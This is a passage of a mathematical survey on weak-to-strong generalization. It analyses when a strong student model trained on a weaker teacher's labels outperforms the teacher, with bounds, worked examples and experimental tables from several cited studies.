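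Ridge regression relies on the same ordering. For uncorrelated features, it keeps the fraction σ²/(σ² + λ) of each contribution, where λ is the penalty strength. At λ = 0.1, the student in the example keeps 91 percent of the target and 9 percent of the mistake, for an error of about 0.05. The penalty also changes which teachers produce an exact match. In the previous section, a penalty that halved the weight made the student worse than a perfect teacher of t = x1. Li and Cai point out that the same student would learn the target exactly from a teacher that exaggerates, with w = 2x1. Wrong labels can therefore be better than true ones if their error offsets the shrinkage.

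Burns and colleagues tried to discourage imitation more directly. They added an auxiliary confidence loss to the training objective, which rewards the student for confident predictions. The student can then lower its total loss by keeping its own answer when the teacher's label contradicts it, so copying the teacher everywhere is not necessarily optimal. On the language classification tasks, this typically closed nearly 80 percent of the gap between GPT-4 and its teacher, up from about half without the added loss.

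But the added term contains no information about the target, and it rewards a confident mistake as much as a confident correct answer. It can only help where the student's own answer is better than the teacher's label. The best method also varied by task. Training through a series of models of intermediate size worked best for chess puzzles, while extra fine-tuning without labels worked best for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues say none of their methods worked consistently in every setting.

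### Mistakes the student cannot copy without making others

Lang and colleagues attribute the gain to how the student treats similar inputs. Their main example is classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible" and negative if "horrible" occurs more often. If the two words occur equally often, the teacher gives no label.

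A student given only which words occur in a text can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and none on anything else. It then reproduces every label the teacher gives and doesn't improve on the teacher. Lang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the representation of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a vector reflecting its meaning, and that student could not fit the teacher's rule exactly.

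The teacher's rule wrongly labels a review positive if it calls a film "an incredible waste of time", but correctly labels it negative if it says "a horrible waste of time". A student that treats the two as paraphrases, and so gives them the same label, has to disagree with the teacher about one of them. If enough mislabelled reviews have correctly labelled paraphrases, fitting the mistakes increases the student's overall disagreement with the teacher's labels.

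Their theorem makes this precise for the inputs that share one true label. Let α, which must be below one half, be the fraction of these inputs that the teacher mislabels. The student is robust at an input if it gives the same label to all of that input's neighbours, such as its paraphrases. The data have expansion c if the following holds for large enough groups of correctly labelled inputs on which the student is both right and robust: whenever such a group makes up a fraction p of the correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours make up more than a fraction c·p of the mislabelled ones. For a student that is robust everywhere and doesn't disagree with the teacher too often, the bound is

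student error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 3c/2)

The bound also has a term for inputs at which the student is not robust. If a fully robust student copied the teacher, its disagreement with the teacher would be zero and its error would be α. But for any positive c, the bound puts that error below α, so no such student can exist. A student can copy this kind of teacher only if it labels some inputs differently from their paraphrases.

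The theorem does not assume that the class contains the target. It also addresses the worry about rich classes, since a class can contain the teacher without harm if training selects a robust member. Lang and colleagues extend the result to students that give most inputs the same label as most of those inputs' neighbours, a more realistic requirement than perfect robustness.

They tested the account on IMDb film reviews, using paraphrases from a language model as neighbours. For the student, they report the worst figures from five training runs.

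| True label | Expansion c | Teacher error | Disagreement | Bound | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

On negative reviews, the student cut the teacher's error by more than half. On positive reviews, where the expansion was lower, it did slightly worse than the teacher. The bound, which comes from a sharper version of the theorem, predicted both outcomes, since it is below the teacher's error in the first row and above it in the second.

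This result comes from one dataset and one very crude teacher. The measured expansion is only an estimate, because finding the true worst case is computationally intractable and Lang and colleagues searched only among classifiers they had trained. Checking expansion also requires true labels to separate the teacher's mistakes from its correct answers.

The account gives little reason to expect the student to correct a bias that affects similar inputs alike. A paraphrase of a long essay is usually about as long as the original, so a teacher that overrates long essays will overrate the paraphrase too. Few of the teacher's mistakes then have correctly labelled neighbours, so c is close to zero, and a perfectly robust student can still copy the entire bias.

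## How close to the target does the student get in models that can be analysed in full?

Theorem 1 ties the gain to the misfit but does not determine the size of the misfit. Predicting that size requires specifying how the inputs are distributed, what the teacher gets wrong and how the student trains. Several theories do this for models simple enough that the student's error can be calculated. In each, the student can represent the target, so the task is realizable. The student can also represent its teacher, so Theorem 1 guarantees no gain. Any gain has to come from a limit on the data or on the training.

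### Labels that are close to random

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a task with yes-or-no labels. The inputs have very many Gaussian features, and the true label is the sign of one of them, x1. In the strong representation, x1 belongs to a small group of features with high variance, and the many others have low variance. The weak representation contains some features from each group, including x1, but the high-variance group stands out less. A linear head on either representation can therefore express the target, and a head on the strong features can also express any teacher. The teacher makes errors because it has too few true labels to find x1 among features that look much alike.

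Both models train by minimum-norm interpolation. With more features than examples, many linear functions reproduce every label exactly, and training selects the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. This favours high-variance features, because a small weight on such a feature has a large effect.

All quantities in the model are powers of n, the number of true labels that the teacher sees. The student sees n^u weak labels. Its representation has n^p features, n^r of which have high variance, about n^(p − q − r) times that of the others. The corresponding exponents for the teacher are p′, q′ and r′. If p′ + 1 < 2(q′ + r′), the teacher's accuracy approaches 50 percent as n grows. The student's result depends on the threshold

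u* = q′ + r′ − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

If u is above u*, the student's error goes to zero, and if u is below it, the student guesses too. The theorem also limits the number of weak labels by requiring u to be below both q + r and ½(p + 1 + q + r − q′ − r′).

In one of the settings that Wu and Sahai plot, the student's exponents can be p = 2.3, q = 0.9 and r = 0.8, and the teacher's are 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4. The teacher performs at chance, since 2.4 < 2.6, and u* is 1.4. For n = 1,000, these exponents correspond to about 8 million strong features and a threshold of roughly 16,000 weak labels, though these figures give only a sense of scale because the theorem is asymptotic. The strong model would also perform at chance if it trained on the teacher's 1,000 true labels, so in this setting a large supply of almost uninformative labels is better than a small supply of correct ones.

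The reason is that a little of the true signal survives in the teacher's labels. On a new input, the student's score is proportional to λx1 + g, where g is independent Gaussian noise with the same variance as x1, and its accuracy is

½ + arctan(λ)/π

At λ = 1 the student is right 75 percent of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as λ grows. Above the threshold, the contribution of x1 grows larger than that of everything else the student has learned from the teacher, because the strong representation gives x1 much more variance than most other features.

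The student reproduces every weak label it trains on, so its misfit on the training inputs is zero and it differs from the teacher only on new inputs. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate the teacher once the weak labels far outnumber the features.

The sharp switch from guessing to perfect accuracy requires the true label to depend on exactly one of the independent high-variance directions. Real tasks rarely meet this condition, and when they don't, the switch would be between two intermediate error levels. In simulations with n = 50, the student's accuracy rose gradually. The student also needs a better representation than the teacher's. If the two representations have the same exponents, no number of weak labels in the theorem's range lets a guessing teacher produce a successful student.

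### The square of the teacher's error

A teacher trained on unlimited true labels may still be weak because its network is too small. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyses networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the outgoing weights. The teacher has few hidden units but the best possible outgoing weights for them. The student has infinitely many units. It starts from zero, follows gradient descent with very small steps on unlimited weak labels, and stops at time T. The target is a combination of finitely many components that the student learns quickly, which makes the task realizable.

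The student learns the components of the teacher's function at different speeds, as in the early-stopping example of the previous section. That example assumed that the teacher's mistake was in a slow component, and Medvedev and colleagues show why a narrow teacher's mistakes tend to be in slow components. Each random unit responds to a mixture of fast and slow components, and a teacher with few units cannot combine them so that the slow parts cancel. Its best approximation to the target therefore contains many slow components that the target lacks. In the networks they study, these extra components account for most of the error once the teacher is wide enough. A student that stops training early enough learns the target and leaves out most of the extra components.

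They prove two rates, with the target scaled so that its average square is 1:

- If the units are linear, and a few input coordinates have much higher variance than the rest, the student error is at most about the square of the weak error, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the number of high-variance coordinates.
- If the units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and the target is an even polynomial, the ratio of student error to weak error goes to zero as the teacher gets wider. Under an extra assumption, that the network's components behave like Gaussian variables, the student error is at most about the weak error to the power 1.49.

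In simulations with a linear target and teachers of 16 to 256 ReLU units, the student's error was roughly 1.18 × ε^1.85 when training stopped at the best point, where ε is the teacher's error. With linear units, the fitted exponent was 2.03. When training continued to convergence, the student's error rose back to the teacher's.

### Why an imperfect teacher rules out a perfect student

Medvedev and colleagues prove that in this set-up the student's error cannot fall below three quarters of the square of the weak model's error, no matter when training stops. Their proof uses only two facts about how the models train.

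Let L be the weak error, and scale the target so that E[t²] = 1. The teacher is the best fit to t on its own features, so E[w(w − t)] = 0, as in the previous section, and therefore E[wt] = E[w²] = 1 − L. The student, for its part, keeps a fraction between 0 and 1 of each component of w, so E[s²] ≤ E[sw]. Completing the square turns this into

E[(s − w/2)²] ≤ E[w²]/4 = (1 − L)/4

So the student lies within a distance of ½√(1 − L) from the function w/2, in terms of ordinary length. The target is further away:

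E[(t − w/2)²] = 1 − (1 − L) + (1 − L)/4 = (1 + 3L)/4

By the triangle inequality, the distance between student and target is at least the difference of these two lengths:

d(s, t) ≥ ¼(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² ≥ ¾L²

| Weak error L | Lowest possible student error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 |

A student can do far better than a good teacher, but not far better than a teacher that has learned almost nothing. The student's error is zero only if the teacher's is zero. The previous section showed this for a perfectly trained linear teacher and a best-fit student, and the bound extends it to students that stop training early. Training a chain of students, each on the labels of the one before, does not help either. Every student in the chain has an error of at least ¼L², because no student's function is larger than its teacher's, and the first teacher's function is already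 too small.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how fast the error of random-feature models trained with a ridge penalty falls as the number of samples grows. The student's error cannot fall at a faster rate than the teacher's if the teacher's settings are optimal, but it sometimes can if they are poor. For instance, a teacher with too small a penalty fits the noise in its true labels, and a student with a well-chosen penalty and size can then always improve on the teacher's rate. In some cases the student attains the best rate that any method can guarantee, even though the teacher's error never goes to zero. The labels such a teacher produces still contain the information the student needs, mixed with errors that better regularization would have removed.

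### When the student can improve at all

In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (October 2026) computed the errors of the same kind of teacher and student at every stopping time. Their inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions. Functions on a sphere split into components called spherical harmonics, whose degree works much like a frequency. A ReLU student learns low-degree components before high-degree ones. A teacher with d^α units can represent components of degree below α.

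For a target with a single degree k below α, the weak error falls like d^−(α − k), and the error of a student stopped at the right time falls like the square of the weak error. ReLU networks therefore reach the lower bound, and the exponent 1.49 was an artefact of the earlier proof. The result assumes, without proof, that formulas derived for Gaussian features also describe the actual network. Simulations at d = 8, 16 and 28 closely matched the formulas.

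The student has to stop in the right window. Suppose the target has degree 2 and the teacher has d⁵ units, so that the weak error falls like 1/d³. The student's error then depends on the highest degree it has learned when it stops:

| Highest degree learned | Student error |
|---|---|
| 1 | does not fall with d |
| 2 | about 1/d⁶ |
| 4 | about 1/d⁵ |
| 6 | about 1/d³, the same as the teacher's |

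Most of the teacher's error is in components near degree 5, the limit of what it can represent. A student that trains past this limit copies the error.

Oliveira and Paquette count only improvements by a power of d, not by a constant factor. When the target has components of several degrees, a student that stops before the teacher's edge improves in this sense exactly when the part of the target it has not yet learned is negligible compared with the weak error. If the teacher can represent every component of the target, the student can meet this condition by stopping between the target's highest degree and the edge.

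If the teacher can't learn the whole target, there may be no good time to stop training the student. In one example, the teacher has d³ units and the target is mostly of degree 2, with about 1/d of its squared size in degree 4. The teacher learns the degree-2 part but misses nearly all of the rest, so its error is about 1/d. The best student's error is also about 1/d. The student can represent the whole target, but the weak labels contain almost no information about the missing part, so changing the stopping time doesn't help.

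The student may fall short of the full quadratic improvement even when the teacher can represent both parts of the target. If the teacher has d⁵ units and the degree-4 part makes up about 1/d⁵ of the target, the teacher's error is about 1/d³ and the best student error is about 1/d⁵, which is the teacher's error to the power 5/3. By the time the student has learned the small degree-4 part, it has also copied the teacher's degree-4 mistakes about the large part.

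### A perfect student exists, but training may miss it

In the random-feature models, the student fits weights to a fixed representation. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) lets the student learn its own features. Each input consists of three patches in random order. Two patches contain signals that indicate the label, and the third contains noise. Some signals are easy and some are hard. A hard signal can be the vector ν or its negative −ν, and both indicate the same label.

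The teacher applies one linear filter to every patch and adds up the results. It gives ν and −ν opposite scores, so on inputs with only hard signals it is right exactly half the time, however it is trained. The student applies many filters, each followed by a ReLU, and can use separate filters for ν and −ν. Oh and colleagues give weights with which the student classifies every input correctly, so the task is realizable. The teacher lacks the nonlinearity. Theorem 1 doesn't apply because the functions the student can reach do not form a convex set.

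The student learns the hard signals from inputs that also contain an easy signal. The teacher uses the easy signal to label these inputs correctly, so the student can learn which label goes with the hard signal. The theorems assume that these mixed inputs are considerably more common than inputs with only hard signals, half of which the teacher labels incorrectly.

Whether the student finds a good solution depends on how much data it has. When data are scarce, it fits all the weak labels, largely by memorizing the noise patches. The result depends on the quantity

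n b² |ν|⁴ / (σ⁴ d)

where n is the number of weak labels, b the share of mixed inputs, |ν| the length of the hard signal, σ the noise level and d the dimension of a patch. Above some constant, the memorization is harmless and the test error is close to zero. Below another constant, the error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only inputs, compared with 0.5 times that share for the teacher. The two constants do not depend on the size of the problem, so the amount of data at which the student starts to succeed is known up to a constant factor.

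With abundant data, the length of training also matters. Early on, the student learns both kinds of signal faster than it can memorize noise. If training stops at the right time, the student predicts the true label of every training input, including those the teacher mislabelled, and its test error is close to zero. If training continues, the correctly labelled inputs soon contribute little loss, so the mislabelled ones dominate the updates. Oh and colleagues observe that the student then forgets what it has learned, though they do not prove that this must happen.

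The experiment covered all three cases with a teacher that was 85.1 percent accurate. A student trained on 75 weak labels fitted them perfectly and stayed close to the teacher's accuracy. With 2,000 labels, it ended up clearly better than the teacher. With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training and then got worse. The student succeeded even though hard-only and mixed inputs were equally common, which falls outside the conditions of the theorems.

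The evidence from more realistic images is weaker. Each image contained two joined handwritten digits, either both odd or both even, surrounded by noise. The digits 4 to 9 were dimmed to make them hard. The student had to tell odd pairs from even ones.

| Weak labels | Teacher accuracy (%) | Student accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| 1,000 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
| 1,500 | 86.4 | 88.5 |
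| 2,000 | 86.7 | 87.4 |
| 2,500 | 85.9 | 86.6 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory predicts. But the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 to 4 points over five runs, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

### When more weak labels do not help

An estimate is consistent if its error goes to zero as the amount of data grows without limit. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) give conditions under which training on weak labels is not consistent, even though the strong model already contains the target. They describe a pretrained model as a mixture of several "concepts", such as different personas in which it could answer. Each concept is a linear function of the input, and one of them is the target. The teacher uses the right concept but in a distorted form. In one of their examples, the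 language model Falcon 7B answers a film question like a pirate, as requested, but names the wrong actor.

The student fits a linear function to the weak labels, with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model's average behaviour. As the number of labels grows, the student approaches a weighted average of the teacher and the pretrained model. Both give the target concept too little weight, so averaging them cannot cancel their errors.

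To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose two concepts are equally likely, with coefficients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the first is the target. The pretrained model's average is then (0.5, 0.5, 0). Let the teacher be (0.6, 0, 0.8). The table gives squared distances from the target's coefficients, which are proportional to the average squared error.

| Function | Coefficients | Squared distance |
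|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.80 |
| Pretrained average | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 |
| Student without a penalty | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.80 |
| Student with the best penalty | (0.53, 0.33, 0.27) | 0.40 |
| Best fit among mixtures of the two concepts | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.08 |

The student with the best penalty halves the weak error, so an inconsistent student can still improve on its teacher. But its error never falls below 0.40, however many weak labels it gets. The last row describes a student that can only mix the two concepts it already has. These mixtures form a convex class that contains the target but not the teacher, so Theorem 1 applies. The gain equals the misfit, 0.72. Somerstep and colleagues likewise show that projecting the weak labels onto the mixtures of the model's concepts would improve the labels.

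This result depends on the teacher having a lasting bias that the student can learn in training. If the teacher's labels are merely noisy, the unpenalized student is consistent, for the reason given in the previous section. In Wu and Sahai's model, the student can also express the teacher's errors, but it has fewer labels than features, so the labels do not determine the teacher's function. Here the number of features stays fixed as the number of labels grows, so the labels eventually determine that function.

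A researcher can't directly restrict a language model to mixtures of its own concepts, so Somerstep and colleagues propose label refinement as a substitute. The researcher shows the strong model some weakly labelled examples in its prompt and asks it to answer the training questions again. The strong model infers the intended concept from the examples but uses its own knowledge to answer. In the film example, GPT-3.5 kept the pirate style and named the right actor. The researcher then fine-tunes the strong model on the new answers.

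Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that neither weak training nor refinement is consistent in a more general version of the framework. Refinement has a lasting error of its own because the examples in the strong model's prompt don't completely exclude the wrong concepts, so the model usually leaves some probability on them.

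They also construct a consistent procedure, which combines estimates of the individual concepts from the strong model's own outputs with estimates from the weak labels of how often each concept occurs. It requires that the data determine the concepts uniquely, and that the teacher's distorted version of each concept still resemble the original of that concept more than any other. They regard the procedure as idealized and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. They tried a rough version with GPT-4o-mini on a persona task, clustering the model's outputs and fine-tuning it on the cluster closest to the weak data. This transferred the persona without loss of accuracy, whereas training on the weak data made the model less accurate and refinement transferred the persona only partly.

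### Assumptions and outcomes compared

Two models with the same representation and training rule can still have different errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses a linear teacher and student that both use minimum-norm interpolation. The teacher trains on noisy true labels. With too few weak labels the student misses much of the target, and with too many it inherits the teacher's noise. The student may have lower error than the teacher for every number of weak labels below the number of features, within one range, or within two separate ranges, depending on the noise and how quickly the variance of the features falls off. This is compatible with Wu and Sahai's finding that a better representation is necessary in their model, because their result concerns improvement from guessing to near-perfect accuracy, whereas here any reduction in error counts.

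| Analysis | Realizable? | What the teacher lacks | What limits copying | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Sahai | Yes | Enough true labels for its representation | Fewer weak labels than features | Near zero above a threshold number of weak labels, guessing below it |
| Medvedev and colleagues | Yes | Hidden units | Early stopping | As low as about the square of the weak error, never below ¾ of it |
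| Oliveira and Paquette, target partly beyond the teacher | Yes | Hidden units for part of the target | Early stopping | May be only a constant factor below the weak error |
| Oh and colleagues | Yes | Nonlinearity | Amount of data, early stopping | Near zero with enough data and the right stopping time |
| Somerstep and colleagues, biased teacher | Yes | An undistorted version of the target concept | Penalty for leaving the pretrained model | Stays above zero with unlimited weak labels |
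| Somerstep and colleagues, noisy teacher | Yes | Precision | Errors average out | Goes to zero without a penalty |
| *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism*, shared linear class | Yes | Noise-free true labels | Number of weak labels | Below the weak error only in certain ranges of that number |

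## What is left of the guarantee when the target lies outside the strong class?

Theorem 1 can fail if the target lies outside the strong class V, and the misfit may then measure a loss instead of a gain. If the target is t = 2x1 + x2, as in the worked example, but the student has a linear head on x1 alone, the nearest function it can reach is 2x1, so the approximation error ε is 1. A perfect teacher, w = t, produces the student s = 2x1. The weak error is 0, and the student error and misfit are both 1. Theorem 1 would predict a gain of at least 1, but the actual gain is −1.

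### The inequality with error terms

Charikar and colleagues cover this situation in their Theorem 2. The class V is still convex and the loss is still the squared difference, but the target may now lie outside V, at approximation error ε. The student also no longer has unlimited data. It is the function ŝ in V with the smallest average loss on n weakly labelled inputs, drawn independently from P. In return, the theorem requires the target, the teacher and every function in V to stay within fixed bounds. With probability at least 1 − p over the draw of the inputs,

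d(ŝ, t) ≤ d(w, t) − d(ŝ, w) + O(√ε) + O((K/n)^¼) + O((log(1/p)/n)^¼)

Here K measures how rich the set of heads is, and O(·) hides constants. The first two terms on the right are those of Theorem 1. The other three vanish as ε goes to zero and n grows.

The √ε term comes from the triangle inequality. Let v* be the member of V nearest to the target. Since v* belongs to V, Theorem 1 holds with v* in place of t:

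d(s, v*) ≤ d(w, v*) − d(s, w)

It remains to put t back. The distance between v* and t is ε, and square roots of distances behave like lengths, so

√d(s, t) ≤ √d(s, v*) + √ε

√d(w, v*) ≤ √d(w, t) + √ε

Squaring each line produces a term in ε and a product of √ε with another length. Altogether, the exchange of v* for t adds

2ε + 2√(ε d(w, t)) + 2√(ε d(s, v*))

to the right-hand side. Because all the functions are bounded, d(w, t) and d(s, v*) stay below a constant, and for small ε the sum is of order √ε.

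The terms in n come from uniform convergence. For a bounded class of limited richness, the average loss on n examples is close to the average loss over P for every function in the class at once, with a gap of order √(K/n). The loss of ŝ on the weak labels therefore exceeds the smallest possible loss by at most some δ of that order. Any student whose loss is within δ of the minimum lies within √δ of the exact projection s, so the distance from ŝ to s is at most of order (K/n)^(1/4), which is where the fourth root comes from.

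Because of the fourth root, halving this part of the bound takes sixteen times as many weak labels. More weak labels do not reduce the √ε term, which shrinks only if the strong class can approximate the target more closely. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a similar bound for the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a loss for predicted probabilities, with a similar √ε term.

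The boundedness condition excludes unrestricted linear heads because their weights can be arbitrarily large. If the features are bounded, capping the weights restores the condition and keeps the class convex, but the target may then lie further outside V. For unrestricted linear heads, the gain has an exact formula, which is more useful than Theorem 2.

### An exact formula for linear heads

With an unrestricted linear head, the teacher and the target each split into a member of V and a remainder that is uncorrelated with everything in V:

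w = s + w′  and  t = v* + t′

The remainder w′ is the part of the teacher that the student does not copy, and its average square is the misfit. The remainder t′ is the part of the target that the student cannot express, and its average square is ε. Because the remainders are uncorrelated with V, both errors separate into two pieces:

weak error = d(s, v*) + E[(w′ − t′)²]

student error = d(s, v*) + ε

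Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gain, and expanding the square gives a second form of it:

gain = E[(w′ − t′)²] − ε = misfit − 2E[w′t′]

Li and Cai derive both forms. In the first, training replaces the teacher's error outside V with the approximation error, so the student improves on the teacher only if the approximation error is smaller. The second form shows when misfit is misleading. Training removes whatever the teacher has captured of t′, and this loss adds to the misfit just as removing a mistake would.

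We can check the formula on the worked example, where the teacher is w = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + x1x2. With a head on x1 only, the student is s = 1.5x1. The remainders are w′ = 0.5x2 + x1x2 and t′ = x2, and their average product is 0.5. The misfit is 1.25, so the gain is 1.25 − 2(0.5) = 0.25. The table adds three other teachers for the same target and head, with ε = 1 throughout.

| Teacher w | Weak error | Misfit | Student error | Gain |
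|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x1 + x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + x1x2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 2x1 + x1x2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x1 − x2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Three of these teachers have a misfit of 1, and their gains are −1, 1 and 3. The first has the correct x2 term, which the student has to drop. The second, 2x1 + x1x2, has no separate x2 term, so the average product is zero and the gain equals the misfit. The third has an x2 term with the wrong sign, and the student gains more than the misfit by dropping it.

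Realizability is therefore sufficient but not necessary for gain to equal misfit. In the essay task, the extra credit of 0.3ab puts the target outside the linear class, with ε = 0.09. The teacher's bonus for length is uncorrelated with ab, so the gain still equals the misfit, 0.25. If the teacher also gave the extra credit, the misfit would rise to 0.34 and the gain would fall to 0.16.

### How much can go wrong

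The average product of two functions is at most the product of their root-mean-square sizes. For w′ and t′, these sizes are √misfit and √ε, so

gain ≥ misfit − 2√(misfit × ε)

The right-hand side is positive whenever the misfit exceeds 4ε. At ε = 0.01, a misfit of 0.05 is enough, and a misfit of 0.25 guarantees a gain of at least 0.15.

This bound also holds for convex classes that are not linear. The general formula, gain = misfit + 2C with C = E[(t − s)(s − w)], was pure algebra and required neither assumption. Writing t − s as (v* − s) + (t − v*) splits C into

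E[(v* − s)(s − w)] + E[(t − v*)(s − w)]

The first term cannot be negative, by inequality (3) with v* in place of t. The second is at least −√(misfit × ε), which gives the same bound. This bound is never weaker than the one from the triangle inequality. In the worked example with a head on x1, the triangle inequality limits the gain's shortfall from the misfit to 5.4, and the direct argument limits it to 2.2. The actual shortfall is 1.

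The lower bound on the gain reaches its minimum, −ε, when the misfit equals ε. So for any convex class, the exact best fit is at most ε worse than its teacher, and the perfect teacher in the table attains this worst case. The √ε in Theorem 2 can make the student's possible loss against its teacher look larger than it is, because √ε limits how far the gain may fall below the misfit. The possible loss itself is of order ε, which is much smaller than √ε when ε is small.

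The gain also has an upper limit. No student can have an error below ε, so the gain cannot exceed the weak error minus ε. The strong ceiling, which is the student's error with unlimited true labels, equals ε. If the teacher's error is already below this ceiling, the student will be worse than the teacher.

A researcher who knows the weak error can also put a floor under ε. The misfit is the teacher's distance from V, and the route from the teacher to V by way of the target is at least as long. In terms of lengths, √misfit ≤ √weak error + √ε, so whenever the misfit exceeds the weak error, ε must be at least

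(√misfit − √weak error)²

For the perfect teacher this gives ε ≥ 1, which is the true value. The estimate assumes that training reached the best fit.

### Why weak labels cannot settle the sign

In the realizable case with a linear head, a researcher can compute the gain without true labels, because it equals the misfit. Outside that case, even the sign of the gain may be impossible to determine without them. For example, the teacher 2x1 + x2 produces the same labels and the same student whether the target is 2x1 + x2 or 2x1 − x2, but the gain is −1 for the first target and 3 for the second.

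Li and Cai also construct a pair of targets for which no teacher is perfect and a strong model trained on true labels would beat both available teachers. The weak labels are again identical for the two targets, and the first teacher's gain is again −1 or 3, depending on the target. Any procedure without true labels, however much unlabelled data it uses, gets the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time for one of the two targets.

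If a researcher assumes that ε lies below some cap, the gain must lie within 2√(misfit × cap) of the misfit. Li and Cai show that this interval cannot be made narrower without further information. It excludes zero if the misfit is more than four times the cap. Abundant pretraining data makes a small ε more plausible, but the researcher cannot confirm from the weak labels that ε is below the cap.

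True labels can settle this, and the researcher needs them only to estimate E[w′t′], which equals E[t(w − s)] because w′ is uncorrelated with everything in V. The researcher can compute w − s on any input without a label, then multiply it by the true score on the labelled inputs and average the products. In the worked example, the products on the four inputs are 4.5, −1.5, 0.5 and −1.5, which average 0.5, as before. In a simplified Gaussian model, Li and Cai find that the number of labels needed to get the sign right does not depend on the number of strong features and grows with the inverse square of the gain, so a gain half as large takes four times as many labels to detect.

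Penalized heads need an extra term. A ridge student leaves part of what it can express in w − s, so the remainder is correlated with V, and the formula becomes

gain = misfit + 2E[s(w − s)] − 2E[t(w − s)]

Li and Cai warn that dropping the middle term can reverse the sign of the estimated gain.

### Synthetic tests with an imperfect representation

In the synthetic test of the realizable case, Charikar and colleagues gave the strong model the true representation, a random five-layer ReLU network that maps 8 Gaussian inputs to 16 features. In a second run, the strong model had to learn its representation, as the weak model did. The strong model had eight layers and the weak model had two. They pretrained both on the same kind of data, ten tasks with 2,000 examples each.

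The rest of the procedure matched the realizable run, with 100 new tasks and 2,000 examples at each stage. A third run skipped pretraining and produced both representations by adding Gaussian noise to every weight of the true network, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for the strong model and 0.05 for the weak one.

| Run | Teacher's representation | Student's representation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
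| Realizable | 2 layers, pretrained | True network | Gain ≈ misfit |
| Pretrained | 2 layers | 8 layers | Gain ≈ misfit |
| Perturbed | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.01 | Gain ≈ misfit |
| Pretrained, roles swapped | 8 layers | 2 layers | Gain ≈ −misfit |
| Perturbed, roles swapped | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.05 | Gain ≈ −misfit |
| Scarce pretraining | 2 layers | 8 layers | Like the swapped runs |

In the realizable run t′ is zero, so gain and misfit had to agree apart from sampling and optimization errors. The pretrained and perturbed runs are more informative because gain and misfit could differ there by 2E[w′t′]. They matched closely, so this quantity was small compared with the misfit. This could be because the strong representation was so good that ε was negligible, or because ε was larger but the teacher's output correlated only weakly with the part of the target that the student could not represent.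 Charikar and colleagues estimated the weak error, the student error and the misfit but not ε, so their plots do not distinguish between these explanations.

There is some reason to take the second explanation seriously for the pretrained run. Pretraining kept the true heads of the ten tasks fixed and trained only the network. Ten heads determine at most ten weighted sums of the 16 true features, so even perfect pretraining would not guarantee that a linear head could express a new task. Any part of the target that neither model can express adds the same amount to both errors and cancels out of the gain. Both models could therefore miss the same large part of the target, and the points would still fall on the line where gain equals misfit.

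Theorem 2 also does not strictly cover these runs, because it assumes bounded functions. Gaussian inputs have no upper limit, and the ReLU features grow with them, so the functions here are unbounded. The formula for linear heads requires only that their average squares be finite, and it applies to the exact best fits here.

Charikar and colleagues repeated the pretrained run with heads that pass the linear score through a tanh, a ReLU or a sigmoid. None of these sets of heads is convex, so neither theorem applies, yet the gain followed the misfit for all three. A local argument may explain this. At a best fit, no small change in the weights reduces the loss, so for smooth heads s − w is uncorrelated with the change in the student's output from any small adjustment of the weights. If the target differs from the student by roughly such a change, the cross term C is close to zero, and gain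 and misfit nearly agree. The argument does not cover the earlier student that could only answer 0 or 3, because its output could not change by a small amount. If this explanation is right, gain and misfit should no longer agree when the student ends up far from the target. The three plots do not test this prediction.

All the synthetic experiments used a single random seed. The 100 points in a plot represent different tasks, but they share one true network and one pair of representations. They show that the relation holds across tasks for that pair, but give less evidence of how it would vary between pairs.

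### When the student has the worse representation

In the swapped runs, the teacher had the better representation. Its labels were almost correct, and the student differed from them only where it could not fit them. The gain was about equal to minus the misfit, so the plots were close to mirror images of the original ones. If the teacher is perfect and the heads are linear, this equality is exact, because the student is v*, the misfit is ε and the gain is −ε.

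A rough calculation for the perturbed run shows why both plots come out so close to a straight line. Let r be the teacher's error outside V, E[(w′ − t′)²]. The gain is always r − ε. If this error is also uncorrelated with t′, the misfit is r + ε. For small weight noise, the output error grows roughly in proportion to the noise, so noise five times as large gives a squared error about 25 times as large. Setting the smaller of the two errors to 1 and treating the teacher's error as lying mostly outside V gives the following:

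| Noisier model | r | ε | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 25 | 1 | 26 | 24 |
| Student | 1 | 25 | 26 | −24 |

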